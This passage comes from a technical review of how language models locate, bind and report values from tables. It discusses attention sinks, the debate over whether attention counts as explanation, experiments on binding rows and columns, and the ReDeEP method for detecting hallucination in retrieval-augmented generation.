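The table received a modest share of attention overall. Outside the middle layers, the system prompt usually received more, although it contained nothing that could answer the question. The likely reason is an attention sink, a token that attracts a lot of attention regardless of its meaning. The sink is usually the first token in the prompt, and it can receive 20 to 50% of the attention, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026).

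Softmax weights always add up to one, so a head must assign its attention somewhere even when no token is relevant. The first token suits this purpose because every later position can attend to it and it can attend only to itself. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) describes earlier work in which such tokens receive high attention but have short value vectors, so they add little to the positions that attend to them. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) argues that this helps keep the hidden states of different tokens distinguishable, because a head that is effectively switched off does not blend them.

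Attention sinks can form at positions other than the first. In *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) produced such sinks by changing which tokens could attend to which, and by increasing the variance of chosen tokens' vectors.

Wang and colleagues' contribution measure separates sinks from useful input. The system prompt contributed little at every layer despite its high share of attention, while the table contributed a lot. Part of this gap may come from size, because the formula sums vectors over all the tokens in each part of the input, and a table can have hundreds of tokens while the system prompt is one short sentence. It is also not settled whether sinks carry information. *BOS Summary* (2026), which deals with models that also process images, cites a recent analysis in which the sink holds information about the whole input and influences the output.

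### The dispute over attention as explanation

When a model attends to the cell 5.9 and answers "5.9", the attention does not necessarily explain the answer. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued against treating attention weights as explanations. In their experiments, the weights often did not correlate with gradient-based measures of importance, which estimate how much the output would change if an input changed slightly. They could also find very different attention weights that led to the same prediction, so neither pattern could be the only possible explanation for it.

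Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the conclusion depends on what counts as an explanation. In their simple diagnostic test, the substitute weights did poorly, so the existence of such weights did not prove the original ones meaningless. A plausible account of a prediction can be useful even if it is not the only one. Grounding, however, requires more than plausibility. Wallat and colleagues showed that a citation can support an answer that the model produced without it, and attention to a cell can likewise accompany an answer that came from elsewhere.

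Other evidence lies between these positions. According to the survey *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022), Serrano and Smith (2019) removed inputs in order of attention and often had to remove many before a classifier changed its decision. The most attended words still tended to matter more than the least attended ones. Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, reject the formal arguments against attention and isolate a part of it that they say causally affects the output. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) finds no definitive theoretical support for either side.

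Many of the early experiments used small recurrent classifiers, an older design, so their results are weak evidence of how a current model reads a table. The underlying problem remains, and deep models add another cause. By the middle layers, the hidden state at the position of 5.9 can hold information from its header and other cells, so attention to that position is not simply attention to the number. The same caution applies to SSR, the attention-based measure used for knowledge graphs in a later section.

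Weighting attention by the vectors corrects for tokens that receive attention but add almost nothing. It does not show whether a large addition pushed the model towards the right answer, the wrong one, or neither. Finding that out requires changing the attention and seeing what happens to the answer. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), a review, argues for such interventions and adds that models often keep working after most of their heads are removed. Even a head that attends to the right cell may therefore be dispensable.

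### Hiding the table from some of the layers

Wang and colleagues set all attention to table tokens to zero in one quarter of the layers at a time, testing five models on three benchmarks with tables in both Markdown and HTML. Masking the table in the first or second quarter lowered accuracy by 44 to 65 percentage points. TAMA, a Llama model with extra training on tables, lost 58.8 points with the first quarter masked and 56.3 with the second, but only 6.5 with the last. The two other Llama-family models showed the same pattern. The two Qwen-family models did badly whichever quarter was masked.

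The size of the drop does not establish Wang and colleagues' conclusion that the early scan is essential, because a mask over every table token takes the entire table away from those layers. The score would fall whether those layers were scanning the table, matching cells to headers or copying a value. Wang and colleagues do not say that the mask applied only to attention from the question and the answer, so it may also have kept cells from attending to their own headers. The model may also never have encountered such attention weights in training, and the survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) warns that altering attention without retraining can bias a test.

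A more selective mask would be more informative. If a broad scan matters, hiding only the irrelevant cells from the early layers should hurt the answer even with the right cell visible. Hiding only the right cell, from one quarter of the layers at a time, would show at which stage the answer depends on it.

TAMA answered nearly as well when its last quarter of layers had no access to the table, so most of the information it needed from the table must already have moved to the question or the answer. This supports the idea that late layers in Llama models work on information gathered earlier.

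It does not support that idea for Qwen models, whose last layers evidently still depend on the table. Another analysis in the same study may explain why. Wang and colleagues converted each layer's hidden states into predictions of the next token and recorded where these began to resemble the final output. This happened at layer 25 in both models they compared, which is the start of the last quarter of Llama-3.1-8B's 32 layers but well inside the last quarter of Qwen2.5-7B's 28. The heads that earlier research had identified as copying information from the prompt also cluster late in Qwen2.5-7B, at layers 19 to 27, while Llama-3.1-8B has some at layers 14 and 15. A late mask may therefore interrupt Qwen while it is still retrieving the value. The three-phase account thus describes Llama models better than Qwen models, at least in the last phase.

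### Right cell, wrong answer

Wang and colleagues also compared attention with correctness on 200 questions that required looking up a value. For each question, they checked whether the right cell was among the 20 that received the most attention in layers 10 to 15. When it was, Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly 65.6% of the time and Qwen2.5-7B 71.2%. Among the wrong answers, the right cell was missing from the top 20 in 52.8% of cases for Llama and 74.4% for Qwen.

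In 47.2% of Llama's wrong answers and 25.6% of Qwen's, the right cell was among the most attended. When the model did attend to the right cell, Llama still answered wrongly about a third of the time and Qwen more than a quarter of the time. Better attention in the middle layers could not by itself prevent these errors. The model may have tied the value to the wrong row or column, replaced it with a remembered fact, or miscopied it. The next section covers the first of these, which is a problem of positional retrieval.

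"Reached" is also a generous description. The medal table has 42 cells below its header, and on a table of that size, a random choice of 20 would include the right cell almost half the time.

Wang and colleagues do not report how often the models were right when the correct cell was missing from the 20, so we cannot tell directly whether a missed cell predicts an error. We can roughly estimate that accuracy by assuming that each model did as well on these questions as on the full set of 2,000, where Llama scored 57.0% and Qwen 62.2%. The published percentages would then imply an accuracy of about 45% for Llama and 58% for Qwen when the cell was missing, which would make attention a useful but weak warning sign. But lookup questions are probably easier than average, and a higher overall accuracy on them would shrink the gap between accuracy with and without the cell in the 20. For Llama, the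 gap would vanish at an overall accuracy of 65.6%. Wang and colleagues' suggestion that attention could help detect errors is reasonable, but these figures do not yet show how well it would work.

### Models that read in both directions

The models discussed so far read from left to right. In a bidirectional model, every position can attend to every other, so a cell's representation can also include information from the rows below it. In *From Table to Cell*, Kwok, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether this brings attention closer to the cells people consider relevant. Two of their bidirectional models, LLaDA-8B and DiffuLLaMA-7B, are diffusion language models, which start with a sequence of blanks and fill them in over several rounds.

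They scored each model with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen relevant cell receives more attention than a randomly chosen irrelevant one. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. They also gave the models up to 50 tables from each of eight benchmarks, each table in five row orders, and calculated how much the AUROC varied across those orders for the same table and question.

| Model | Reading direction | AUROC | Variation across row orders (standard deviation) |
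|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Left to right | 0.623 | 0.138 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Left to right | 0.628 | 0.123 |
| DiffuLLaMA-7B | Both, adapted from a left-to-right model | 0.639 | 0.123 |
| LLaDA-8B | Both, from the start of training | 0.677 | 0.074 |
| ModernBERT (149 million parameters) | Both, from the start of training | 0.569 | 0.046 |

LLaDA's attention matched the human labels most closely, especially on tables where fewer than a tenth of the cells were relevant. But on the financial tables of TAT-QA it scored 0.544, below both Qwen models. Overall, it still gave an irrelevant cell more attention than a relevant one in almost a third of comparisons.

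DiffuLLaMA began as a left-to-right model and gained bidirectional attention later. When the rows were shuffled, its attention shifted as much as Qwen3-VL's, so Kwok and colleagues concluded that a model has to read in both directions from the start of training to gain stability. This is plausible, but the models also differ in training data and size, so reading direction may not be the only cause. Stability also has to be judged alongside accuracy. ModernBERT's attention changed least of all, but its AUROC was not far above chance. Its attention barely distinguished the relevant cells to begin with, so shuffling the rows could not make it much worse.

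The variation in the Qwen models fits the drop in scores that Dong and colleagues saw after shuffling, but Kwok and colleagues measured only attention under shuffling, not the answers. *Exploring the Robustness of Language Models for Tabular Question Answering* (2024) examines both attention and accuracy. After changes to the input, shifts in attention entropy correlated with losses in accuracy, most strongly in the middle layers, but the altered table could have caused both.

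### Labels for relevant cells

The reliability of AUROC depends on the quality of the labels. People marked the relevant cells from scratch for 100 questions. Kwok and colleagues then tried five GPT models on 20 of these and chose GPT-5, whose selections agreed best with the human ones. GPT-5 drafted labels for all eight benchmarks, and people reviewed every draft, which produced 1,600 labelled examples. Most of the "human-verified" labels therefore began as model drafts, and a reviewer may accept a reasonable draft where an independent annotator would have chosen other cells.

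Kwok and colleagues also report that GPT-5 agreed with the human-verified labels on 93.0% of 76,157 cells, which they take as a sign that people and models can label relevance reliably. But high agreement is easy to reach here because most cells in a table are irrelevant to any one question. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.68, and even that may be too high because GPT-5 had drafted most of the labels.

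### Using attention to supervise reasoning

Kwok and colleagues use these labels in TABALIGN, a system that checks whether a model attends to the right cells as it reasons:

1. LLaDA writes a plan in which each step names the column it needs and sometimes the row.
2. Software turns each step into a mask, with a 1 for every named cell and a 0 for the rest.
3. Qwen3-VL-8B carries out the step, and a verifier called TABATTN measures its attention to each cell.
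4. The verifier returns a score, which the model sees before its next step.

The score starts from the overlap between attention and mask,

$$R=\frac{\sum_{c} a_c\,m_c}{\sum_{c} a_c}$$

where $a_c$ is the attention on cell $c$ and $m_c$ is its value in the mask. A logistic function with two parameters converts $R$ into the final score. Kwok and colleagues fitted those two numbers on the 1,600 examples, using whether the final answer was correct as the target. They did not retrain either language model.

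In one example, the model was asked for total liabilities and stockholders' equity "as reported", but it attended to the "as adjusted" figures and returned 60,513 instead of 62,740. The step received the maximum content-based score because it had the right form, but its overlap score was only 0.068. After that low score, the system reached the right figure.

The check would be weaker on the invented patient. If a plan step names only the potassium column, the attention weights of 0.67 on 5.9, 0.24 on 4.1 and 0.09 on creatinine give an overlap of 0.91. A model that attended only to 4.1, the reading from the wrong date, would score a perfect 1. The verifier can catch this misbinding only if the plan also names the row.

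Kwok and colleagues tested whether any sharply focused attention would produce a high overlap. On 20 questions from WTQ, they replaced the human-verified mask with random masks of the same number of cells. Qwen3-VL's overlap was 0.119 with the real mask and 0.079 with random ones, so the overlap does depend on relevance. However, only about 12% of the model's attention to the table fell on the relevant cells. The verifier uses attention from the last four layers, whereas Wang and colleagues found the narrowest focus in the middle ones, so measuring other layers might give a stronger signal.

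The overlap was useful as feedback. With the same planner and reasoning model, accuracy averaged 81.9% over six benchmarks, compared with 77.1% for a score based on shared words. Using LLaDA instead of Qwen3-VL as the planner added 2.9 points on a slightly different set of six benchmarks. That gain is weak evidence that bidirectional attention helps with tables, because the planner never receives the whole table, only the question, the column names, the data types and at most 15 sample values.

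These results don't show that attention to the named cells produced the better answers. Kwok and colleagues describe the overlap as a proxy for grounding and leave the causal test to future work. In that test, they would remove or replace the named cells and see whether the answer changes.

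## How a model ties a value to its row and column

Wang and colleagues found that a model's middle layers focus on the cells that a question needs. But focusing on a cell does not by itself tie its value to the right row and column. To report the potassium on 2 March, a model must link 5.9 to both the date and the test. It must also keep 5.9 apart from 4.1, which has the same header, and from 1.0, which has the same date. Researchers call this linking binding, and a failure to do it correctly is misbinding.

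Most research on binding uses sentences such as "Ann loves pie", where each value has one partner. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found that models mostly give the person and the food a shared tag, called a binding ID, and match the tags when answering, rather than copying one word's content into the other. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) linked the tag to the order of mention. Editing the hidden states of Llama-2-7B along the direction that encodes this order changed which attribute the model gave for an entity. If order were all that mattered, the model would look up a value by counting to the right entry, and could easily miscount in a long table.

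### Position, name and pointer

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, argue that models combine order with two other signals. For the potassium on 2 March, the three would work like this:

- *Positional retrieval*: the model works out that 2 March is the first row and fetches the value from the first row.
- *Lexical retrieval*: the model keeps the name "2 March" and fetches the value that goes with that name.
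- *Reflexive retrieval*: the model follows a pointer to the 5.9 itself, which it obtained earlier in its processing.

Left-to-right reading makes something like the pointer necessary, even though it sounds circular. In "Tim loves tea", the hidden state at "tea" can include information about Tim, but the state at "Tim" cannot include information about tea, because "tea" comes later. So the model cannot answer "Who loves tea?" by searching for a name already labeled "tea".

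In an ordinary prompt all three signals lead to the same word. Gur-Arieh and colleagues separated them with pairs of prompts such as this one:

| | Original prompt | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| Pair 2 | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| Pair 3 | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| Pair 4 | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |
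| Answer | tea | pie |

The researchers ran the model on the second prompt and saved the hidden state of the last token, at a layer just before the model retrieves its answer. Then they ran the original prompt and overwrote the same hidden state with the saved one. Given the original list, the model would now answer jam if the saved state contains "pair 2", ale if it contains "Ann", and pie if it contains a pointer to "pie". If overwriting the state has no effect, the answer remains tea.

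An answer of "pie" is ambiguous, because the saved state might already contain the answer instead of a pointer to it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore changed the second prompt so that its answer was "cod", a word missing from the original list. The model did not answer "cod" when they patched the same layer as before, but it did when they patched the next layer. The earlier state must have held a pointer, which had nothing to point to in the original list.

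### Lists of twenty

The experiments covered nine open models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. The most detailed results come from the smallest, Gemma-2-2B, on lists of 20 groups with three words each. For the first and last groups, position determined the answer almost entirely. In the middle, it explained only about 20% of the model's behaviour, and many of the remaining answers came from groups close to the one that position indicated. The lexical and reflexive signals were more precise there. The model relied mostly on the lexical signal when the question asked for the last word of a group, and on the reflexive signal when it asked for the first.

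The 20% figure is how often the model's answer follows the position signal when the patch makes the three signals point to different answers. It is not an accuracy rate. In an unpatched prompt, the signals point to the same answer, so an imprecise position signal lowers accuracy only if the other two are also weak.

To describe the mixture, Gur-Arieh and colleagues gave each group $i$ a score:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}\big(i \mid i_P,\sigma(i_P)^2\big) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_R\}$$

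Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the groups that position, name and pointer indicate. The position term is a bell curve, so groups near $i_P$ also receive some score, and its width $\sigma$ depends on where $i_P$ lies in the list. The other two terms each add to the score of only one group, because $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The $w$ terms are weights learned from the patching results.

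On held-out combinations of the three indices, the formula's probabilities matched Gemma's with a similarity of 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call this 95% agreement, but it measures the similarity of whole probability distributions, not the share of answers the formula predicted. Position alone scored 0.44, below the 0.50 for giving every group the same probability. That score makes position look worse than it is, because the position-only version put all its probability on a single group. When a bell curve spreads the probability to nearby groups, position alone averages about 0.76. Much of the improvement therefore comes from allowing for near misses, and the rest comes from adding the name and pointer.

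The signals also weakened when Gur-Arieh and colleagues inserted filler sentences between the groups, up to about 10,000 tokens in total. The lexical signal declined, and positional information almost disappeared from the first half of the list, except for the first group. Long free-text notes between the readings in a health record might have the same effect. *Seeing to Generalize* (2026) reports a related failure in a model trained only on text. The model matched items by counting positions and failed on longer sequences, where the position numbers were unfamiliar.

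### A grid of entities and relations

A value in a table needs two indices, one for its row and one for its column, while a list of people and their favourite drinks needs only one. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2026) looks for both indices using short generated texts. One text says that Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin. Sean is entity 1 and Jose is entity 2; birthplace is relation 1 and current home is relation 2. Austin therefore has the indices (2, 1) and Berlin has (2, 2).

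Dai and colleagues collected the hidden state of each attribute word, such as "Berlin", at layer 15 and paired it with its two indices. They then used partial least squares regression, which finds the few directions in which the hidden states vary most closely with the indices. Two to five directions, out of several thousand dimensions, were enough to recover both indices almost perfectly. When they plotted the words along the first two directions, the points formed a grid, with entities along one axis and relations along the other. The pattern appeared in both models they tested, Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B.

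A regression can find information that the model never uses, so they tried to move answers around the grid. They avoided direct questions such as "Where does Jose live?", which a model might answer by matching phrases, and used analogies instead. In "Sean to Phoenix, Jose to?", the model has to infer from the example that the relation is birthplace, and the answer is Austin. The intervention then took three steps:

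1. They averaged the difference between the grid positions of words with relation index $j$ and words with index $j+1$. This gives a step $s$ from one cell to the next.
2. They added the step to the hidden state $h$ of the example word, here "Phoenix", in the middle layers: $h^{*} = h + \alpha\,W^{\top}s$. The matrix $W$ projects hidden states onto the grid, its transpose $W^{\top}$ converts the step back, and $\alpha$ sets the strength.
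3. They compared the model's scores for the original answer and for the answer in the next cell.

If the model uses the grid, "Phoenix" now stands for relation 2, and the preferred answer should change from Austin to Berlin. In all five subject areas, the original answer's score fell and its neighbour's rose.

Dai and colleagues also compared pushing hidden states along the grid directions with pushing them along random ones. Accuracy fell steadily with stronger pushes along the grid directions but hardly changed along random ones, so not every disturbance breaks the lookup. This control is fairly easy to pass, however, because in a space of thousands of dimensions a random direction usually has little overlap with the directions the model uses. A harder control would push along directions that encode something else about the same words, such as whether the city is in Europe.

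The grid directions encode more than order. Relations with similar meanings, such as "works as" and "serves as", produced similar positions in the grid. Table columns with similar headings may therefore also have similar positions and be easier to confuse. The relation index also depended more on the order in which the text first introduced the relations than on their order in later sentences, and in a table the columns first appear in the header row.

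Dai and colleagues used generated text, with three entities and four relations in their examples. Their results don't show whether the grid stays precise over 20 rows, where Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that position became vague.

### When a later entry replaces an earlier one

Records also change. Suppose the laboratory finds that the potassium of 5.9 was a typing error and adds an entry correcting it to 3.9. A model could replace the old link as soon as it reads the new entry, or it could keep both entries and work out which one applies only when a question requires it.

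Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, tested these two possibilities with a prompt about boxes. The prompt says that Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. It then tells the model to swap the contents of R and S and asks what is in R. Oh and Demberg patched hidden states at different points to see where the new arrangement took effect.

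A patch at the full stop after the swap instruction had a small effect, mostly limited to the box in the question. A patch at the colon where the answer begins had a stronger and more consistent effect for all three boxes. Information about the sock also reached the answer directly from its first mention, without passing through an updated version of Box R. Oh and Demberg conclude that the model keeps the original pairs and redirects the lookup from R to S at retrieval.

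Researchers traced much of this behaviour to a small part of the network. In Gemma-2-9B, they kept 38 of the 672 attention heads working and replaced the output of the others with averages. The model still chose the right object 89% of the time, compared with 100% for the full model. When they kept 38 random heads instead, it chose correctly 34% of the time, about the same as guessing among three objects. They found similar circuits in Gemma-3-12B and two Llama models, although the heads in the Llama models stored the binding information differently.

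A correction should remove the old value, here 5.9, whereas a swap keeps both objects and changes only where they belong. If models nevertheless treat corrections like swaps, the old value stays available, and the model returns it whenever the redirection to the new value fails. Models should then often return outdated values from records with amendments. The safest remedy would be for the software to remove superseded entries before flattening the record, though auditors will need the original.

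### Direct tests on tables

All three of these studies used sentences, which have no header row, separators or columns to count. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Language Models Understand Tables?*, ran causal tests on table lookup. They generated 500 Markdown tables with 4 to 20 rows and columns, filled with random words so that no model could know the answers from training. Each question named one row and one column. Accuracy ranged from 38.8% for Qwen3-0.6B to 98% for Qwen2.5-32B. Most of the analysis concerns Qwen3-4B, which scored 90%.

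Zhang and colleagues describe three stages in Qwen3-4B, which roughly resemble the attention phases that Wang and colleagues found. The model matches the names in the question to the table's row and column names up to layer 16, locates the cell in layers 17 to 23, and carries the cell's value to the last token from layer 24 onward.

The model relied on a small set of attention heads to find the row. Zhang and colleagues zeroed the output of the 20 heads that attended most selectively from the row name in the question to the same name in the table, and accuracy dropped from 94.4% to about 5%. Disabling 20 random heads lowered it by 13.8 points, and disabling the equivalent heads for column names lowered it by only 6.6. Without the row heads, 29.4% of answers came from the right column but the wrong row, compared with 11% after disabling random heads. Most of the failures were of other kinds,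 so the row heads probably do more than choose a row.

The model found the column mainly by counting separators. Zhang and colleagues swapped columns in a table, then replaced the outputs of chosen attention heads with those from the original table. The effect score is 0 if this changes nothing and 1 if it fully restores the model's preference for the original answer. Heads that tracked the column number at the separators scored 0.958, and heads that tracked it at the cells scored 0.025. For row numbers, the separator heads scored 0.527.

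They also added stray separators to the target row. With the extra marks before the target cell, accuracy fell from 72.6% to 26.2%, but with the marks after it, accuracy was still 68.8%. Random characters of the same length did little damage in either place. This is good evidence for counting, but not of careless reading. In the invented record, a stray separator would look like this:

```
| Date | Potassium (mmol/L) | Creatinine (mg/dL) |
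|---|---|---|
| 9 March | | 4.1 | 1.4 |
```

A conventional table parser would also put 4.1 under creatinine here, because the error is in the text. A program should catch the error before a model reads the text.

Zhang and colleagues trained linear probes, simple formulas that estimate a property from a hidden state, to read each cell's row and column number. The estimates became less accurate as the number of rows and columns rose. Adding a multiple of one vector to a header's hidden state shifted the model's preference towards the column that many places away. The effect was weak for a move of one column to the right, at about 0.2, and strong for a move of four.

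The middle stage is the least secure part of this account, because the paper is inconsistent about where the question goes in the prompt. Its formal description puts the question after the table, but its printed example puts the question first. If the question came last, two runs with the same table and different questions would have identical states at every cell, so patching those states from one run into the other would have no effect. The effect that Zhang and colleagues report at the target cell therefore requires the question to come first, but heads can attend from the question back to the table only if the question comes last. The tests with disabled heads, exchanged columns and stray separators do not depend on resolving this inconsistency.

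The Llama models also behaved differently, in that patching their table cells had almost no effect. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the last token fetches the value directly from the table. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) found internal representations of row and column numbers in Markdown tables as well. This makes some kind of coordinate system more plausible, but the evidence is only correlational.

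Differences between model families may come from their training data. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks from scratch and found that varied data, not the design of the network, determined whether binding IDs developed. When the data had little variety, networks on a related task learned shortcuts from individual tokens. Extra training on tables that all share one layout could therefore teach a model that layout instead of how to look up values, much as the G1 models learned the numbering of graph nodes.

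### What should go wrong in a table of 20 rows

Suppose the invented patient's record grows to 20 rows, one for each blood sample, and gains a column for creatinine clearance, an estimate of how much blood the kidneys clear of creatinine per minute. The experiments suggest where a model would go wrong:

| Question | Likely wrong answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Potassium in row 10 | Potassium from row 9 or 11 | Position is vague in the middle of a list |
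| Creatinine on any date | Creatinine clearance on the same date | Similar relations lie close together in the grid |
| Potassium on a date with two samples | Potassium from the other sample | The date matches both rows |
| A value to the right of a stray separator | A value from a neighbouring column | The model counts separators |
| A reading that a later entry corrects | The reading before the correction | The original link may survive the update |

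A model will probably pick the wrong column more often than the wrong row. Ma and colleagues saw this pattern in tables written row by row. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that this is because a model can match a row by its name, which is on the same line as the value, but has to count to find the column. Matching by name helps less when row names are hard to tell apart, as in a long series of dates. The sentence experiments used only distinct names, so they probably underestimate how often a model picks the wrong row when names are similar.

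The date's position in the row should also matter. If the date comes last, as in Dong and colleagues' tables with reversed columns, the model has to rely on something like the reflexive pointer.

Comparing embeddings, which are vectors that summarise a text, would be a poor way to catch these errors. *Semantically Similar, Yet Not Answerable* (2026) shuffled values within table columns and found that embedding models were relatively insensitive to the change. A table with its potassium readings on the wrong dates could therefore have almost the same embedding as the correct table.

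The predictions are easy to test without access to a model's internals. *NeedleInATable* (2025) contains about 142,000 questions that each ask for a single cell. A researcher could move the row with the answer to every position in its table, run each version at temperature zero, and record how many rows and columns separate each wrong answer from the right cell. If the wrong answers came evenly from all over the table instead of clustering in rows next to the right one, the position-based account would not carry over from sentences to tables.

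## When remembered facts override the supplied data

A model can find the right row and column for a question and still report something it learned in training, such as a typical potassium of 4.0 instead of the recorded 5.9. A common explanation is that attention heads copy the 5.9 from the record, while feed-forward layers supply the 4.0 from knowledge stored in their weights.

### Feed-forward layers as memory

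Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, described a feed-forward layer as a large set of paired vectors called keys and values. For a hidden state $h$, the layer's output is

$$\mathrm{FF}(h)=\sum_i c_i\,v_i,\qquad c_i=\phi(h\cdot k_i)$$

The key $k_i$ responds to some pattern in the text so far, and $c_i$ measures how strongly. The function $\phi$ typically turns negative numbers into zero, so a key that does not match contributes nothing. The value $v_i$ raises the scores of certain next tokens.

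Suppose a model has written "Potassium on 2 March was", and one layer has just three keys (the numbers are invented):

| Pattern the key responds to | $h\cdot k_i$ | $c_i$ | Effect of the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A potassium reading | 2 | 2 | Adds 2 to the score of "4.0" |
| A number found earlier in the prompt | 0.5 | 0.5 | Adds 0.5 to the score of "5.9" |
| Football | −1 | 0 | None |

If attention has already added 3 to the score of "5.9", the value in the record, that value outscores the remembered one by 3.5 to 2. If attention has added only 1, the remembered value scores higher, by 2 to 1.5.

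Geva and colleagues tested this account on a 16-layer model of Wikipedia text. They sampled 160 of its 65,536 keys and gave graduate students the 25 training passages that activated each key most. The students found at least one recurring pattern for every key. Keys in the lower layers often responded to passages ending in a particular word, while keys in the upper layers responded more to topics, such as television shows.

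The link from keys to values was weaker. In the upper layers, a value's top-ranked token matched the token that followed the training passage that most strongly activated its key in up to 3.5% of cases, compared with 0.0004% by chance. A typical input activated hundreds of keys per layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every value in it. A remembered potassium level is therefore probably spread over many keys and layers.

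The hidden state $h$ also includes information that attention has gathered from the prompt, so a feed-forward layer's output depends on the prompt as well as on memory. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses the same formula and presents knowledge retrieval as only one interpretation of the layer.

### Triples and paragraphs

One hypothesis is that a triple constrains these layers less than a paragraph does. The triple "Poland capital London" states the claim once, in an unusual form. A paragraph about London as the Polish capital repeats the claim and surrounds it with related words, which gives attention more places to copy from and may activate more keys that favour London.

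Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, partly tested this on 31 open models with up to 32 billion parameters. In their basic prompt, they stated that the capital of Poland is London and then asked for the capital of Poland. When they replaced the bare statement with a coherent passage of about 120 tokens, the rate of answers that followed the prompt rose in every model, by a median of 19 percentage points.

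Length alone might explain part of this. Putting an unrelated paragraph about plant cells between the statement and the question raised the rate for Pythia-2.8B, an older open model, from 29% to 93%. In other model families, the same filler sometimes lowered the rate, by as much as 39 points, so length cannot be the whole explanation.

Another kind of filler, which looked more like a flattened table, listed the true capitals of other countries. Pythia models of almost every size gave fewer answers that followed the false statement when this list was longer. A database with one surprising value among many familiar ones might have the same effect.

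All of these prompts used sentences, so they did not test the claim about triples. *Context-DPO* (2024) describes a suitable benchmark, which turns Wikidata triples into passages and then swaps in a false object. A researcher could give a model either the altered triple or the altered passage, with filler to make them equally long. If the model still answered from memory more often with the triple, the triple's form would matter. Weakening the feed-forward layers in both conditions would then show whether those layers produce the difference.

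### ReDeEP

The idea that copying heads and feed-forward memory have separate roles comes largely from Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*. They studied retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds documents and adds them to the prompt. Their main analysis used Llama-2-7B-chat and RAGTruth, a dataset of responses in which people had marked the hallucinations. Its tasks are question answering, news summarization and writing text from structured data.

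For each generated token $n$, ReDeEP calculates two scores. The *external context score* of head $m$ in layer $l$ is

$$E_n^{l,m}=\cos\!\Big(\frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{j\in I}h_j^{L},\;h_n^{L}\Big)$$

where $I$ is the tenth of the context tokens that the head attends to most, and $L$ is the last layer. The score is high if the generated token's final hidden state points in a similar direction to the average state of the tokens that the head attended to. (SAS, a measure in the next section, also compares vectors of the answer with vectors of the supplied facts.)

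The *parametric knowledge score* of a feed-forward layer is

$$P_n^{l}=\mathrm{JSD}\big(q(h_n^{l-1}+a_n^{l})\,\big\|\,q(h_n^{l})\big)$$

Here $q$ is the logit lens, which converts a hidden state directly into probabilities for the next token. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero if two sets of probabilities are identical. The score measures how much the layer changes the prediction, whether or not the change came from memory. A layer that helped to turn a copied 5.9 into the next word would also score highly.

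Late feed-forward layers had higher parametric scores in hallucinated responses than in truthful ones, and 1,006 of the 1,024 attention heads had lower context scores. The agreement among heads is weaker evidence than it looks, because every head's score uses the same final hidden state of the generated token. If that state drifts away from the context in general, almost all the scores will fall together.

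The attention heads whose scores best separated truthful from hallucinated responses tended to be *copying heads*, which raise the probability of the tokens they attend to. Sun and colleagues also found that, in 77.5% of hallucinations, the model had attended to the relevant part of the source, as judged by GPT-4o, so the information was usually lost later. Wang and colleagues' result on tables is consistent with this, since Llama attended to the right cell in nearly half of its wrong answers.

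To test for causes, Sun and colleagues intervened on the model while it processed truthful responses:

1. They replaced the attention scores of 32 copying heads with random noise and did the same to 32 other heads in the same layers.
2. They multiplied the output of five late feed-forward layers by ten and did the same to neighbouring layers.
3. They measured how much less probable the truthful text became.

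Interfering with the copying heads and the chosen feed-forward layers did more damage than interfering with the comparison groups. This shows that these components matter for truthful text, but not that they cause ordinary hallucinations. A tenfold increase is far outside normal operation, and the researchers did not check whether the model switched to a remembered fact or just produced worse text.

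The researchers also tested a milder intervention meant to reduce hallucination. On RAGTruth, whenever the hallucination score crossed a threshold, they multiplied the copying heads' output by five and the feed-forward layers' output by 0.2. GPT-4o rated the resulting answers somewhat more truthful. This is better evidence for the account, but because the researchers changed both components together, it doesn't show which change helped.

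As a detector, ReDeEP depends mostly on the context score. The table gives the AUROC on RAGTruth for the version that scores each token, where 0.5 is chance:

| Model | Parametric score only | Context score only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.695 | 0.723 | 0.733 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.721 | 0.804 | 0.818 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.610 | 0.734 | 0.752 |

Adding the parametric score improved detection by only 0.01 or 0.02. The gain was larger, 0.04 to 0.10, in a version that scores passages, but that version computes context scores with a separate embedding model, so its results are weaker evidence about what happens inside the Llama models.

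The best settings also varied a lot. For Llama-3-8B, the token version used 30 of the model's 32 feed-forward layers on RAGTruth and only one on Dolly, the other dataset. The RAGTruth setting therefore gives little evidence that remembered facts come from a few late layers.

### Later corrections to the account

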